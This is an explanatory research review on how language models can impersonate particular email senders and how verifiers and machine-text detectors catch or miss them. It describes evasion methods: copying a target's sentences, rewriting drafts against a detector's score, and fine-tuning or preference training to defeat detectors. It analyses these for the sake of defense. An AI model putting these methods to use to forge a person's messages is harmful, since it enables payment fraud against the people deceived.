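In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested stronger models in December 2025 and January 2026. From 2,144 Amazon product reviewers, they chose the 100 whose reviews were most alike in style. For each person, every model read three of their reviews, about 2,100 words in total, and wrote a new review of 600 to 900 words about a different kind of product. Each model did this with two sets of samples and two prompts per person, producing 400 reviews.

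The researchers converted the texts into LUAR style embeddings and measured the cosine distance between each imitation and its samples. An imitation passed if the distance was below 0.2648, the threshold that best separated same-author pairs of reviews from different-author pairs in the larger group. In that group, the average distance was 0.20 for same-author pairs and 0.37 for different-author pairs.

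| Model | Mean distance, simple prompt | Mean distance, detailed prompt | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 | 0.30 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0% |

Claude's imitations were about as far from the target's reviews as a stranger's review typically is. Those by the GPT, DeepSeek and Grok models were farther away. The detailed prompt contained instructions to match the target's sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone without copying sentences. It slightly improved some models' imitations and made Grok's much worse.

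Even at Gemini's pass rate, a style flag would keep most of its value as evidence. If the detection rate in the worked example with 50,000 emails a day fell from 95% to 67.5%, the likelihood ratio of a flag would fall only from about 30 to about 21. For an attacker who only prompts a model, these results are closer to OpenEFA's view than to Proofpoint's.

### What gave the forgeries away

The models used too varied a vocabulary. Zeng and Nini cut the forgeries and the targets' own texts to the same length and compared them on three measures. The first was the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The second was entropy, which is higher when the next word is harder to predict from overall word frequencies. The third was the size of the text after file compression, which shrinks repetitive writing more. The forgeries scored higher on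 all three in emails, text messages and tweets. GPT-4o didn't reuse words and constructions often enough to pass for a person.

ChatGPT's ordinary writing has the same trait. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) compared 120 essays by four versions of ChatGPT with essays by 240 people on the same question. The ChatGPT essays were more diverse on all six measures, though two of those measures also rise with text length. The two newest versions, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed most from the human writers. Among the people, neither education nor having English as a first language made a significant difference, so a test based on lexical diversity might not single out colleagues who write in a second language. However, the researchers didn't ask ChatGPT to imitate anyone, and newer models may behave differently.

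Vocabulary doesn't help with the email to Tom. None of its 29 words occurs twice, so its type-token ratio is 1, the highest possible value, but so would be the ratio of many genuine notes of that length. The ratio becomes useful only when a text is long enough for a person to start repeating words.

Most forgeries also contained too few of the target's habitual phrases. Gupta and Ishihara compared three of each person's reviews with three of their others and found 58 exact sentence matches in total for the 100 people. For every model except Gemini, the imitations had between 1 and 47 exact matches with the samples under either prompt. The detailed prompt banned copying, which may have made this worse for some models, since a person's style includes the sentences she always uses. If Dana asks Tom to "get the invoice paid" every month, a forger who avoids her exact words will sound less like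 her.

The third trace was the model's own style. Gupta and Ishihara used counts of words and two-word phrases to train a classifier to tell the six models and the human reviewers apart. Although the models were imitating 100 different people, the classifier was right about 87% of the time overall and more than 95% of the time on human reviews.

Some of those habits may be typographical. Contractions such as "I've" and "don't" were among the classifier's most useful features, and several appear twice in the list, probably because the software counted versions with straight and curly apostrophes as different words. If so, an attacker could remove part of the evidence with find-and-replace.

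Newer models still have recognisable default styles. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name the company behind stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models. It was right for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. In its explanations, it mentioned curly quotation marks in GPT's writing and a mixture of curly and straight ones in Gemini's, which fits the apostrophes in the reviews. These texts weren't imitations either, so the finding doesn't show that models keep their default styles when someone asks them to write like Dana.

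### Why Gemini's score misleads

Gemini 3 Pro came closest to its targets largely by copying them. Its imitations contained 743 sentences that matched the samples exactly under the simple prompt, and 690 under the prompt that forbade copying. Both counts are at least eleven times the number of exact matches Gupta and Ishihara found between people's own reviews. Gemini also reused sentences with the product name replaced. In one reviewer's complaint about her "Proctor-Silex", it changed the name to "the off-brand torture device" and kept the rest of the sentence.

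The 32.5% pass rate is therefore little evidence of whether Gemini could write something new in a particular person's style. It does show a weakness in the verifier. LUAR measured how similar two texts were but could not tell when the similarity came from one reusing the other's sentences, so an attacker could pass by copying sentences instead of imitating the style.

An overlap check can detect this kind of copying. For each sentence in a new message, the software looks for the most similar sentence in the sender's past mail. One way to measure the similarity is to list every run of three consecutive words, called a trigram, in each sentence. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of trigrams, the Jaccard score is

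$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The first sentence has seven trigrams and the second has eight. They share five of the ten distinct trigrams, so the score is 0.5, where identical sentences would score 1.

Gupta and Ishihara averaged each author's highest score. The average was 0.33 between a person's own reviews, above 0.90 for Gemini, and between 0.09 and 0.29 for the other models. Genuine reviews scored between the two kinds of forgery, so a defender could treat both too much and too little overlap as suspicious.

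Defenders would have to set the limits from each sender's own mail. Dana may send Tom nearly the same reminder every month, and a limit based on product reviews would flag it. Chance matches are also more likely with a long sent folder than with three reviews. A careful forger could stay within Dana's normal range by copying only a sentence or two. But the forger can copy only what Dana has already written, and she may never have told Tom that Corvane's bank details have changed, so the forger would have to make up the most important sentence.

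### Consistent writers are easier to imitate

Gupta and Ishihara also looked at why some people were easier to imitate than others, which Afroz and colleagues had left open. They measured how far apart each person's six reviews were and compared this with how far the imitations were from the samples. People whose reviews were closer together tended to be imitated more closely. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.66 for Gemini, 0.51 for Claude and between 0.38 and 0.45 for Grok and the two GPT models. It was 0.23 for DeepSeek, which was not statistically significant.

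An unusual style was not reliably easier or harder to imitate. The researchers measured how far each reviewer's average embedding was from those of the nearest other reviewers, and this distance didn't predict imitation quality for any model. To imitate someone well, a model seems to need a clear pattern in their writing, whether or not that pattern is rare.

Some of the correlation may come from using the same embedding to measure both consistency and imitation, as the researchers acknowledge. Part of this effect is simple geometry. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and an imitation's score is its average distance from the samples. If $g$ is the imitation, $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the samples and $c$ is the average of the samples, then

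$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(g,r_i)=\frac12\lVert g-c\rVert^2+\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert r_i-c\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right depends on how far the imitation is from the centre of the person's writing. The second depends only on how scattered the samples are, so the total is higher for an erratic writer even if the model matches the centre exactly.

The geometric effect was probably small in this experiment. With three samples, the second term is a third of the average distance between them. That average ranged from about 0.09 to 0.15 across the 100 people, so scatter alone could change the score by only about 0.02. Gemini's scores varied much more, averaging 0.30 with nearly a third below 0.2648. The embedding could still link the two measures in less obvious ways, so a second, unrelated verifier would be a useful test.

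A style check works best on people who write the same way every time, but if the finding holds for email, those people also give a model the clearest pattern to copy. Dana could make herself harder to imitate by varying her style, but the check would then flag more of her real mail.

A separate threshold for each sender might solve part of the problem. Gupta and Ishihara used a single threshold of 0.2648, which was loose for the people they had chosen, whose representative reviews were on average only 0.13 apart. At a limit of 0.20, most of such a person's own writing would still pass, and many imitations that pass at 0.2648 would be rejected. The benefit depends on whether the gap between a person's genuine texts and the forgeries is narrower for consistent writers, which the correlations don't establish.

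The pass rates come from the 100 most consistent of 2,144 reviewers, so the same models would probably have imitated an average reviewer less closely.

### How far the results reach

The verifiers may have rejected the forgeries because they detected machine text, rather than a mismatch with the supposed sender's style. On Enron mail, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for Zeng and Nini's GPT-4o forgeries than for genuine texts by other people. Since a rejection rate can't exceed 100%, LUAR must have rejected at most 59% of the other people's texts, so it was poor at telling employees apart. Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR and STAR may be detecting machine text, although nobody intended them to.

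*Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* (2024) describes machine-text detectors that use style embeddings and need only a few examples of a model's writing. According to *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026), such detection is robust even when someone paraphrases the text or asks the model to adopt a persona.

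It can't easily explain all the rejections, though. LambdaG and the impostors method rejected most of the forgeries, but slightly less often than they rejected genuine texts by other people, as one would expect if GPT-4o had moved a little closer to the target's style. The distinction matters to a company as soon as Dana starts drafting with a model herself.

The age of the models is another limit. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and even the models in Gupta and Ishihara's test are now about a year old. Desai and colleagues give some indication of what a late-2026 model can do without any samples. For each of 565 accounts, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the username and the name of a Reddit forum, and had it write two comments in that account's style. Then they asked the same model who had written each comment.

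For 166 accounts, the model had classed the user as familiar and had also recognised the user's real comments. It named the right user for at least one of the two imitations for 74 of these accounts (45%), and for none of the 149 accounts that met neither condition. The same model wrote and judged the comments, and it may have recognised a user's favourite subjects instead of the style, so the 45% isn't comparable with the pass rates for reviews. The result does suggest that an attacker may not need any samples to imitate an executive who has published a lot online. To imitate someone like Dana, whose writing is mostly in private mailboxes, the attacker would still have to get hold of her mail.

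With access to Dana's mailbox, the attacker would have thousands of samples instead of three or five, but pasting more of them into the prompt may not help much. Wang and colleagues found little change when they varied the number of samples from two to ten. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new message made the imitations worse. For Enron mail, the share of imitations with the right author among the top five guesses fell from 69% to 36%, perhaps because similar emails show less of a person's range. An attacker who gives the model only Dana's invoice emails might therefore do worse than one who picks emails at random. Training a model on the whole mailbox is a different, stronger attack.

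All three studies also used much longer texts than the email to Tom. The Enron emails that Wang and colleagues selected averaged 309 words, and each of Zeng and Nini's Enron texts combined several messages. In a 29-word message, a model has fewer chances to make a mistake and a verifier has less to measure. The detection rates for reviews of 600 words or more may not hold for a short payment request.

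The software results don't show whether a forgery would fool Tom. Gupta and Ishihara point out that a text that fails verification may still convince a reader who isn't paying close attention to style. None of the three studies tested the forgeries on people who knew the supposed author.

The attackers in these experiments had no feedback from the verifiers. In Zeng and Nini's most elaborate method, GPT-4o voted on its own drafts, which selected the one it judged most convincing. An attacker with access to the style check could use that to choose a draft instead.

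## Attacks that use detector feedback or extra training

What an attacker can gain from the style check on Dana's mail depends on how much they know about it.

| What the attacker knows | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the check | Write the best imitation possible and send it |
| A public model similar to the check | Test drafts on that model and hope the real check gives similar scores |
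| The check's scores | Submit drafts and keep the changes that make the score less suspicious |
| The check's full parameters (the numbers it learned in training) | Calculate which changes to a draft would lower the suspicion score most |

An attacker inside Dana's account can read her sent folder, which the check used to build her profile. Style models such as LUAR are also free to download. The attacker could therefore build a rough copy of the check and practise on it without sending any emails.

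### Mimicry attacks on intrusion detection

Computer security researchers met this problem long before language models. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied software that watches a computer's programs for signs of a break-in. To open a file, for example, a program sends the operating system a request known as a system call. A detector called pH records the runs of six consecutive calls that a program makes in normal use and treats unfamiliar runs as suspicious. This record serves the same purpose as a sender profile.

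In a mimicry attack, the intruder does damage through a sequence of actions that the detector accepts as normal. Wagner and Soto started with a file server attack that the detector pH caught, and looked for a version it would miss. They could not disguise the original because three of its system calls always raised an alarm, so they redesigned the attack to do similar harm without those calls. A search program then mixed the new attack's eight calls with more than a hundred harmless ones so that pH would accept every run of six calls as normal. Finding this sequence took a few hours.

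Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knew how the detector worked, because the workings of a widely used defence are hard to keep secret. They also assumed that the attacker could approximate its record of normal behaviour by examining other machines with the same software. They warned that a successful detector could become ineffective, since attackers would build evasion into their standard tools. They therefore asked that every paper proposing a new detector include an analysis of how an attacker might evade it. Few designers of email style checks have done this. Stringhini and Thonnard simulated a weak imitator, and Dube left adaptive evasion to future work.

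The experiment covered one attack, one server program and one detector, and Wagner and Soto never ran the disguised attack on a protected machine. They say they showed that the risk exists, but not how large it is. The comparison with email is also imperfect. An attacker can phrase a payment request in thousands of ways, which makes disguise easier, but the message still has to persuade Tom. Adding a hundred harmless sentences might get the request past the detector, but Tom might find it odd that Dana had sent such a long message.

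### Why one study reports 78% success

According to Gupta and Ishihara, it is contested whether machine imitations can get past authorship verification. They contrast the failures that Zeng and Nini found with *Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025), which reports success rates of up to 78% for impersonation and 92% for hiding an author's identity. Feedback doesn't explain the difference, because neither team's attacks used the verifier's scores.

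Alperin and colleagues attacked BigBird, a neural network that reads two texts and scores how likely it is that the same person wrote both. They used fan fiction, with each text cut to about 250 tokens, and celebrity tweets, joined into texts of at least that length. They set the score threshold for a same-author verdict so that BigBird wrongly rejected same-author pairs at the same rate as it wrongly accepted different-author pairs. An attack succeeded if it reversed a correct verdict.

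To hide an author's identity, a model paraphrased one of two texts by the same author. This worked 6% to 83% of the time on fan fiction, depending on the model and prompt, and 54% to 92% of the time on tweets. For impersonation, the models rewrote other people's stories in the style of one of five prolific fan-fiction authors. Success ranged from 11% to 79%, depending on the author, method and number of sample stories (the paper's summary gives 78% as the maximum). It averaged 50% with Mistral, a small open language model, and 55% with a larger model from the same family. How easy an author was to imitate depended on the method. For one author, one method succeeded 77% of the time and another 42%.

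Hiding an author's style is easier than imitating someone else's because a text can move away from its author's style in any direction, while an imitation has to reach one specific style. Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025), in *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, also found that hiding tends to outperform mimicry when models do both to the same texts. A fraudster writing as Dana has to imitate Dana's style, so the 92% rate should not be used to estimate the risk.

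The verifier and the measure of success probably explain more of the remaining gap between Alperin and colleagues' impersonation results and those of Zeng and Nini than the attack does. Alperin and colleagues used Mistral, a much weaker model than Zeng and Nini's GPT-4o, so better imitation is unlikely to explain the gap. Their verifier, BigBird, compared pairs of short texts, whereas Zeng and Nini's verifiers had, for tweets, 2,000 tokens of known writing and 500 of questioned writing. Alperin and colleagues also measured success by reversed verdicts, which may reflect very small changes in score if the original scores were close to the threshold. Zeng and Nini reported how strongly the calibrated scores favoured each side.

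Alperin and colleagues also had no control group of stories that a model had rewritten without imitating anyone's style, so some of the successes could come from rewriting itself. Similarly, verifiers in Wang and colleagues' study accepted most emails that a model had written without seeing the author's work. Some rewrites also changed the story. In one example, a third-person account of a man knocked over by a pair of wings became a first-person account with a sentence that began "Holy crap". An attacker rewriting an invoice can't change its content so freely.

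Still, attacks of this strength would weaken a style check considerably. If they reversed 78% of the correct rejections in the worked example with 50,000 emails a day, the check would catch 21% of forgeries, almost the same as the 22% assumed there for an imitator. A flag would again be only about 7 times as likely for a forgery as for a genuine email. At the attacks' average success rates of 50% to 55%, it would be about 13 to 15 times as likely.

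### Twenty rounds of feedback

In *Beating the Style Detector*, Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026) first measured how well newer models imitate people without a detector's scores, then tested what an attacker can do with those scores. They used short personal texts, such as thank-you letters, apologies and wedding vows, that 81 people had written for an experiment on editing machine drafts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote 324 new texts, nearly all of 100 to 200 words. For each text, the model received the person's notes for the task and one sample of their unassisted writing. The researchers then used LUAR to measure how similar the new text was to a second sample, which the models had never seen.

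Two unassisted texts by the same person had an average similarity of 0.701. Drafts by an older OpenAI model, o4-mini, which had seen no sample, averaged 0.498. If $s$ is the average similarity for another kind of text, then

$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{s-0.498}{0.701-0.498}$$

People who edited the o4-mini drafts to sound like themselves closed 24% of the gap, while the two newer models closed 71% and 75%. This compares ways of working rather than writing skill, because the people had to start from a draft in someone else's style.

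Maier and colleagues then trained classifiers on the LUAR embeddings to separate each kind of text from unassisted human writing. They tested each classifier on people whose texts it had not seen in training. A higher AUC means the classifier separates the two better.

| Text | Average similarity to the person's own writing | Share of gap closed | Classifier's AUC | AUC from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
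| o4-mini draft | 0.498 | 0% | 0.999 | 0.818 |
| o4-mini draft after human editing | 0.546 | 24% | 0.971 | 0.565 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 imitation | 0.643 | 71% | 0.952 | 0.517 |
| GPT-5.5 imitation | 0.649 | 75% | 0.931 | 0.880 |

A text can be very close to a person's writing and still be easy to recognise as machine-written. This could happen if every imitation differed from its target slightly and in the same direction. The average similarity would be high because each imitation would still be close to its target. But a classifier trained on hundreds of imitations could learn the shared direction and recognise it in imitations of people who were not in its training data.

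Length explains much of the GPT-5.5 result, since a classifier using only word count scored 0.880. An attacker could remove this clue by varying the length. But a classifier trained on Opus's drafts, whose length is almost no help in detecting them, scored 0.913 on GPT-5.5's drafts. So the two models seem to share some stylistic traits as well, and length may matter less than Maier and colleagues suggest.

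#### Rewriting against the score

The classifier gives each text a score, which is positive for "machine" and negative for "human". Maier and colleagues trained the classifier for Opus's drafts on 64 people and then froze it. They selected the five drafts it flagged most confidently among those for the other 17 people. An Opus 4.7 agent rewrote each of these over 20 rounds. In each round, the agent saw the current draft's score and had to lower it while keeping the content and staying within the length range.

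The average score fell from 3.13 to −0.16. Two of the five texts, a thank-you note and a letter, reached the human range, and a third text ended within 0.04 of it. All five scores were still falling after 20 rounds, so Maier and colleagues expect that more of the texts would reach the human range in a longer run.

With only five texts, two successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The researchers chose the drafts that were hardest to disguise, so typical drafts might need fewer rounds. However, they had no comparison group that the agent rewrote 20 times without seeing scores, so some of the fall may come from rewriting alone. The detector also stayed fixed throughout.

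More importantly for Dana, this detector looks for machine-written text and doesn't test whether two texts have the same author. An agent can lower a machine-text score by writing like any human, including one who sounds nothing like her. Maier and colleagues did not report whether the rewritten texts stayed close to the style of the people they were meant to imitate. The 71% and 75% figures are average similarities, so they don't show how many texts a verifier would accept at a given threshold.

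The same loop could work against a style check, with closeness to Dana's style as the score. The attacker would learn directly from each round whether the draft sounded more like her. But a much smaller range of writing would pass, and this experiment can't show how many rounds the attacker would need.

### What extra training adds

Some detectors fail even when the attacker never sees a score. Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026), in *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, had Gemini rewrite 991 machine-written answers, giving it a writing sample from one of 55 named authors each time. The median score from QuillBot's commercial machine-text detector fell from 100% to 0%, but results varied widely by author. Every rewrite scored 0% for ten authors, while the average stayed above 50% for six others, most of whom write explanatory prose.

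The drop can't be attributed to the authors' styles alone. The rewrites were about four times as long as the originals, and some reused phrases from the human sample. This reuse was associated with lower scores. Ameen and colleagues also did not compare these rewrites with ordinary rewriting.

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by continuing its training on chosen texts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the two methods for imitating the styles of award-winning authors. Graduates of creative writing programmes and models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in an author's style. Readers then saw two unlabelled excerpts, one by a model and one by a graduate, and chose the one closer to the author's style.

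Readers with creative writing degrees preferred human imitations to those from prompted models by about six to one. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors, the same readers chose the model's excerpt about 74% of the time, and general readers chose it about 80% of the time. The machine-text detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither detector flagged any of the human writing.

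This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can remove the traits that these detectors look for, but weaker evidence about style checks, because Chakrabarty and colleagues did not run authorship verification on the excerpts. Readers also compared the machine's excerpts with those of other imitators, not with the author's own writing, so an excerpt can be preferred to a talented graduate's imitation of Margaret Atwood and still be easy to tell from Atwood's prose.

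Training and generation cost a median of $81 per author, and imitations were not noticeably better for authors with more text to train on. Based on the prices Chakrabarty and colleagues give, the smallest collection must have been a little under a million tokens, or about 8,000 emails of 100 words each. A long-serving executive's sent folder could therefore be large enough, but emails are shorter and more repetitive than novels, so the result may not carry over.

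#### Training a model to seem human

Another method, preference training, adjusts a model's parameters so that it favours one text in each pair it is given. Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, paired human news articles with a model's own versions and trained the model to favour the human ones. They tried this with randomly chosen pairs and with the pairs that differed most on features such as sentence structure. The table shows how often three detectors then caught news texts by Llama 3.1, a small open model, at a false alarm rate of 5%.

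| Detector | Before training | After training on random pairs | After training on selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mage | 99.7% | 5.7% | 17.6% |
| Radar | 99.5% | 76.2% | 57.1% |
| LLM-DetectAIve | 42.8% | 1.0% | 4.4% |

Before the language model was trained, Mage was 20 times as likely to flag a machine-written article as a human one. After the model was trained on random pairs, Mage was 1.1 times as likely, so a flag was almost no evidence of machine writing. LLM-DetectAIve flagged human articles more often than machine ones after the training. About 7,400 pairs were enough to produce these results. The effect was smaller for a second model, Gemma 2, so the size of the drop depends on the model as well as the detector.

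The training moved the model towards human news writing in general, without using the detectors' scores. The detectors failed because they had relied on the differences that the training reduced. The training did not target any particular journalist's style, so a style check against one journalist's past work might still have rejected the model's articles.

### The fingerprints that remain

Detectors based on style embeddings have held up much better against this kind of training. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026; first posted in May 2025) tested one called StyleDetect, which compares a text's style embedding with those of 100 texts the model wrote before the training. In the main test, preference training against a different detector, FastDetectGPT, cut that detector's AUC from 0.65 to 0.35, meaning it usually rated machine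 texts as more human than human texts. StyleDetect's AUC fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, and it was still 0.96 when the training targeted StyleDetect itself.

StyleDetect's advantage could come partly from having examples of the model's writing. To check this, the researchers gave the same 100 examples to a detector that compares meaning instead of style, and its AUC never exceeded 0.67 in these tests. StyleDetect's advantage therefore came mostly from style. Pedrotti and colleagues did not test a detector like StyleDetect, so their trained models may have kept a recognisable style even when Mage could no longer detect them.

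Rivera Soto and colleagues think the fingerprints survive because there is no single human style. A model that learns only to seem less like a machine isn't taught which person to write like, so it ends up with a style that matches no real person's. But an impersonator imitates a particular person, so this protection may not apply to forged email.

The researchers tested that possibility by building a stronger attack. They trained a small language model to rewrite machine text in the style of a given person, based on 16 samples of that person's writing. They then trained it further to evade a detector they had built to recognise the model's output. The model had no access to the nine detectors used in the final test, yet it evaded all of them, including those based on style, when they judged one text at a time.

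Averaging a detector's scores over several texts helped detection recover. Five texts were enough to detect the attack on blogs, a kind of writing absent from the model's training, but the attack stayed hard to detect on Reddit comments with up to 50. A defender would need to detect the impersonation before Dana's hijacked account had sent 50 emails.

Pooling texts may not always restore detection either. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* describes a method for hiding authorship when an analyst has several texts to compare.

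In the 2026 paper, verification of two Reddit texts at a time stayed close to chance (AUC 0.48 to 0.57). The method makes a writer hard to recognise without making the text resemble anyone else's, so the result shows only that an attacker can plan for pooling.

### How defenders can reply

The simplest defense is to hide the detector's scores, since a yes-or-no verdict gives an attacker much less guidance than a number. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, all five drafts started far inside the machine range, so the verdict alone would have stayed "machine" for many rounds, and the agent couldn't have told which changes helped. Hiding scores doesn't stop the other attacks. Pedrotti and colleagues used no scores, and Rivera Soto and colleagues trained against their own detector, which someone with Dana's sent folder can also do.

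Limits on queries have a similar weakness, and they must also be strict. At the one query per second that Duman and colleagues suggested, an attacker could finish 20 rounds in 20 seconds. Limiting the number of *rejected* drafts would be better, as many websites do with wrong passwords. Suppose the system locks Dana's account after two rejections in a row. With a false alarm rate of 3.2% and 33 emails a day, she would lock herself out about once a month if her false alarms were independent. They probably aren't, because a day of hurried typing on her phone could produce several. IdentityMailer is even stricter and asks for a code after the first rejected email.

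A defender can also train the detector on attacks. Radar's developers had trained it against software that paraphrased machine text to evade it, which may be why it kept more than half of its detection rate when Mage lost nearly all of its. For Dana's mail, the firm could have several language models imitate her and add the results to the training data as forgeries. It could also recalibrate the check on these imitations, so that the likelihood ratios are no longer based on the assumption that every forger writes like an ordinary colleague. But the attacker may use a model that the firm didn't try, or train a new one against the updated check. The firm would have to do this work for every employee it wants to protect and repeat it as models change.

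Combining detectors makes evasion harder when a change that fools one makes the text easier for another to catch. Rivera Soto and colleagues found this with TinyStyler, an earlier tool for rewriting text in a person's style. TinyStyler lowered StyleDetect's AUC from 0.98 to 0.87 but raised the AUC of Binoculars, which measures how predictable the words are, from 0.79 to 0.92. A forger who copies Dana's sentences to pass a style-embedding check faces a similar problem if the firm also checks for copied text.

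The drawback is more false alarms. If the firm flags an email whenever any of three detectors does, and each wrongly flags 1% of genuine mail, the combined rate could reach 3%. Stricter thresholds would lower it, but each detector would then miss more forgeries. Rivera Soto and colleagues' own attack also shows that nine detectors can all fail on the same text when they examine only the wording. Checking something other than the wording adds more protection, because however often the attacker rewrites the email to Tom, the attacker still has to give him new bank details.

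## When honest senders also write with language models

Writing assistants change Dana's genuine mail, whereas the attacks described so far change only the forgery. Dana might type "can you get this paid today?" and let the assistant in her mail program turn it into "Could you please arrange payment of the attached invoice today?" The request is hers, but the email now has the stiff wording that might once have made Tom go to her office to check.

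### How common assisted mail is

Recent surveys count the people who use AI, not the emails written with its help, so they give only a rough idea of how common such emails are. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 32% of U.S. workers surveyed in March had used AI on the job to write communications, documentation or instructions. In Gallup's second-quarter figures, reported in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026), 52% of employees used AI in their role and 51% of those users wrote or edited with it, or about 27% of all employees.

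Most employees don't use AI every day. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts daily use for any purpose at 16% of employees in August, though it was 29% in finance and 44% in technology. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) covered email specifically and included people without jobs. Only 20% of American adults had ever used AI to write an email to someone, and 52% said they would not consider it.

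A company is therefore likely to have some employees who type everything themselves, some who draft nearly everything with a model, and others who switch between the two. How much the model contributes also varies. Among the people in the YouGov poll who write with AI, 45% had used it to reword sentences, 22% to write whole documents or messages that they then edited, and 14% to write whole ones that they sent unedited.

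People often change little in a model's output. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) found that workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, across ten kinds of task. In an email experiment in *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), people who had a model generate whole replies accepted 72% of the first drafts and spent about 17 seconds on average on the editing screen.

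### One sender with two styles

Imagine that a style check uses a single measurement. Dana's typed emails average 0 on it, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Her assisted emails average 5 with the same spread, and they make up a share $p$ of her mail. If $D$ is the distance between the two averages, the variance of all her mail together is

$$\text{variance}=1+p(1-p)D^2$$

If one email in five is assisted, the variance is $1+0.2\times0.8\times25=5$, so the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 2.2. The table shows the results if the check flags any email more than two standard deviations from the profile's average and both kinds of mail follow a bell curve.

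| Profile built from | Range accepted | Typed mail flagged | Assisted mail flagged | All genuine mail flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed mail only | −2 to 2 | 4.6% | 99.9% | 24% |
| All mail together | −3.5 to 5.5 | 0.03% | 32% | 6.4% |

The combined profile cuts the false alarms but more than doubles the range of writing that passes. It also accepts messages around 2.5, a style Dana almost never uses, and still flags a third of her assisted mail. A real check uses hundreds of measurements and may draw a more flexible boundary, but it must still either accept more writing or flag more of Dana's.

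The shift in real email can be large. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, trained two programs to identify which of a fixed group of people wrote a message. One used a support vector machine on short sequences of characters and words, and the other used LUAR. They then had a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrite genuine messages for clarity and professionalism, and ran the programs again.

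| Type of text | Number of authors | Character and word sequences: before → after | LUAR: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 50 | 81% → 43% | 82% → 15% |
| Enron emails | 20 | 94% → 65% | 71% → 19% |
| News articles | 25 | 91% → 81% | 71% → 70% |

Some of the accuracy on Enron mail came from signatures and quoted messages. Without them, LUAR's accuracy was 58% before rewriting and still fell by 39 percentage points after it. Rewriting with GPT-4o-mini or a Gemini model lowered accuracy about as much as rewriting with the small model, but correcting only grammar and spelling lowered it far less. LUAR's results on news barely changed because each journalist covered a particular subject, and rewriting didn't change the subject.

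Pooling several messages didn't solve the problem. LUAR identified all 20 bloggers when given eight original posts from each, but its accuracy levelled off at about 50% with rewritten posts. These figures measure how often a program picks the right person from a list, so they don't translate directly into a false alarm rate. But they suggest that a check built on Dana's typed mail would fail to match much of her heavily rewritten mail to her.

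Asking the assistant to keep the author's voice helps only partly. In *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrote 300 personal stories. All three changed 13 features of style in the same direction, using fewer function words, contractions and first-person pronouns, and longer, more varied words. An instruction to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by 32% on average but did not reverse them. It did more to keep the models from adding flourishes than from removing contractions and function words. That matters for methods like LambdaG, which rely heavily on function words.

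An unusual style can therefore mean that Dana had help. *Human-AI Collaboration or Academic Misconduct?* (2025) uses authorship verification to estimate how much AI helped students with their own work. For court cases, *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recommends treating AI involvement as a competing hypothesis. For Tom, the hypotheses are that Dana typed the email, that Dana had a model draft it, or that someone else sent it.

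### Machine writing as a clue

If Dana never used a model, signs of machine writing would be strong evidence of forgery. Suppose a machine-text detector flags a share $d$ of model-written emails and a share $f$ of typed ones. Every forgery is model-written, and so is a share $p$ of Dana's genuine mail. With forgery on top, the likelihood ratio of a flag is

$$\frac{d}{p\,d+(1-p)f}\le\frac1p$$

A detector with $d=0.95$ and $f=0.01$ gives a ratio of 95 when $p$ is zero. The ratio falls to 4.8 when a model writes one genuine email in five, and to 2 when it writes half of them. Even with a perfect detector, the ratio can't exceed $1/p$, because the detector flags Dana's assisted mail as reliably as the forgeries.

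Authorship verification has the same weakness when it relies on signs of machine writing. For example, the varied vocabulary of GPT-4o's imitations helped Zeng and Nini's verifiers reject them. If Dana's genuine mail comes to have a similarly varied vocabulary, the verifiers will tend to reject it too.

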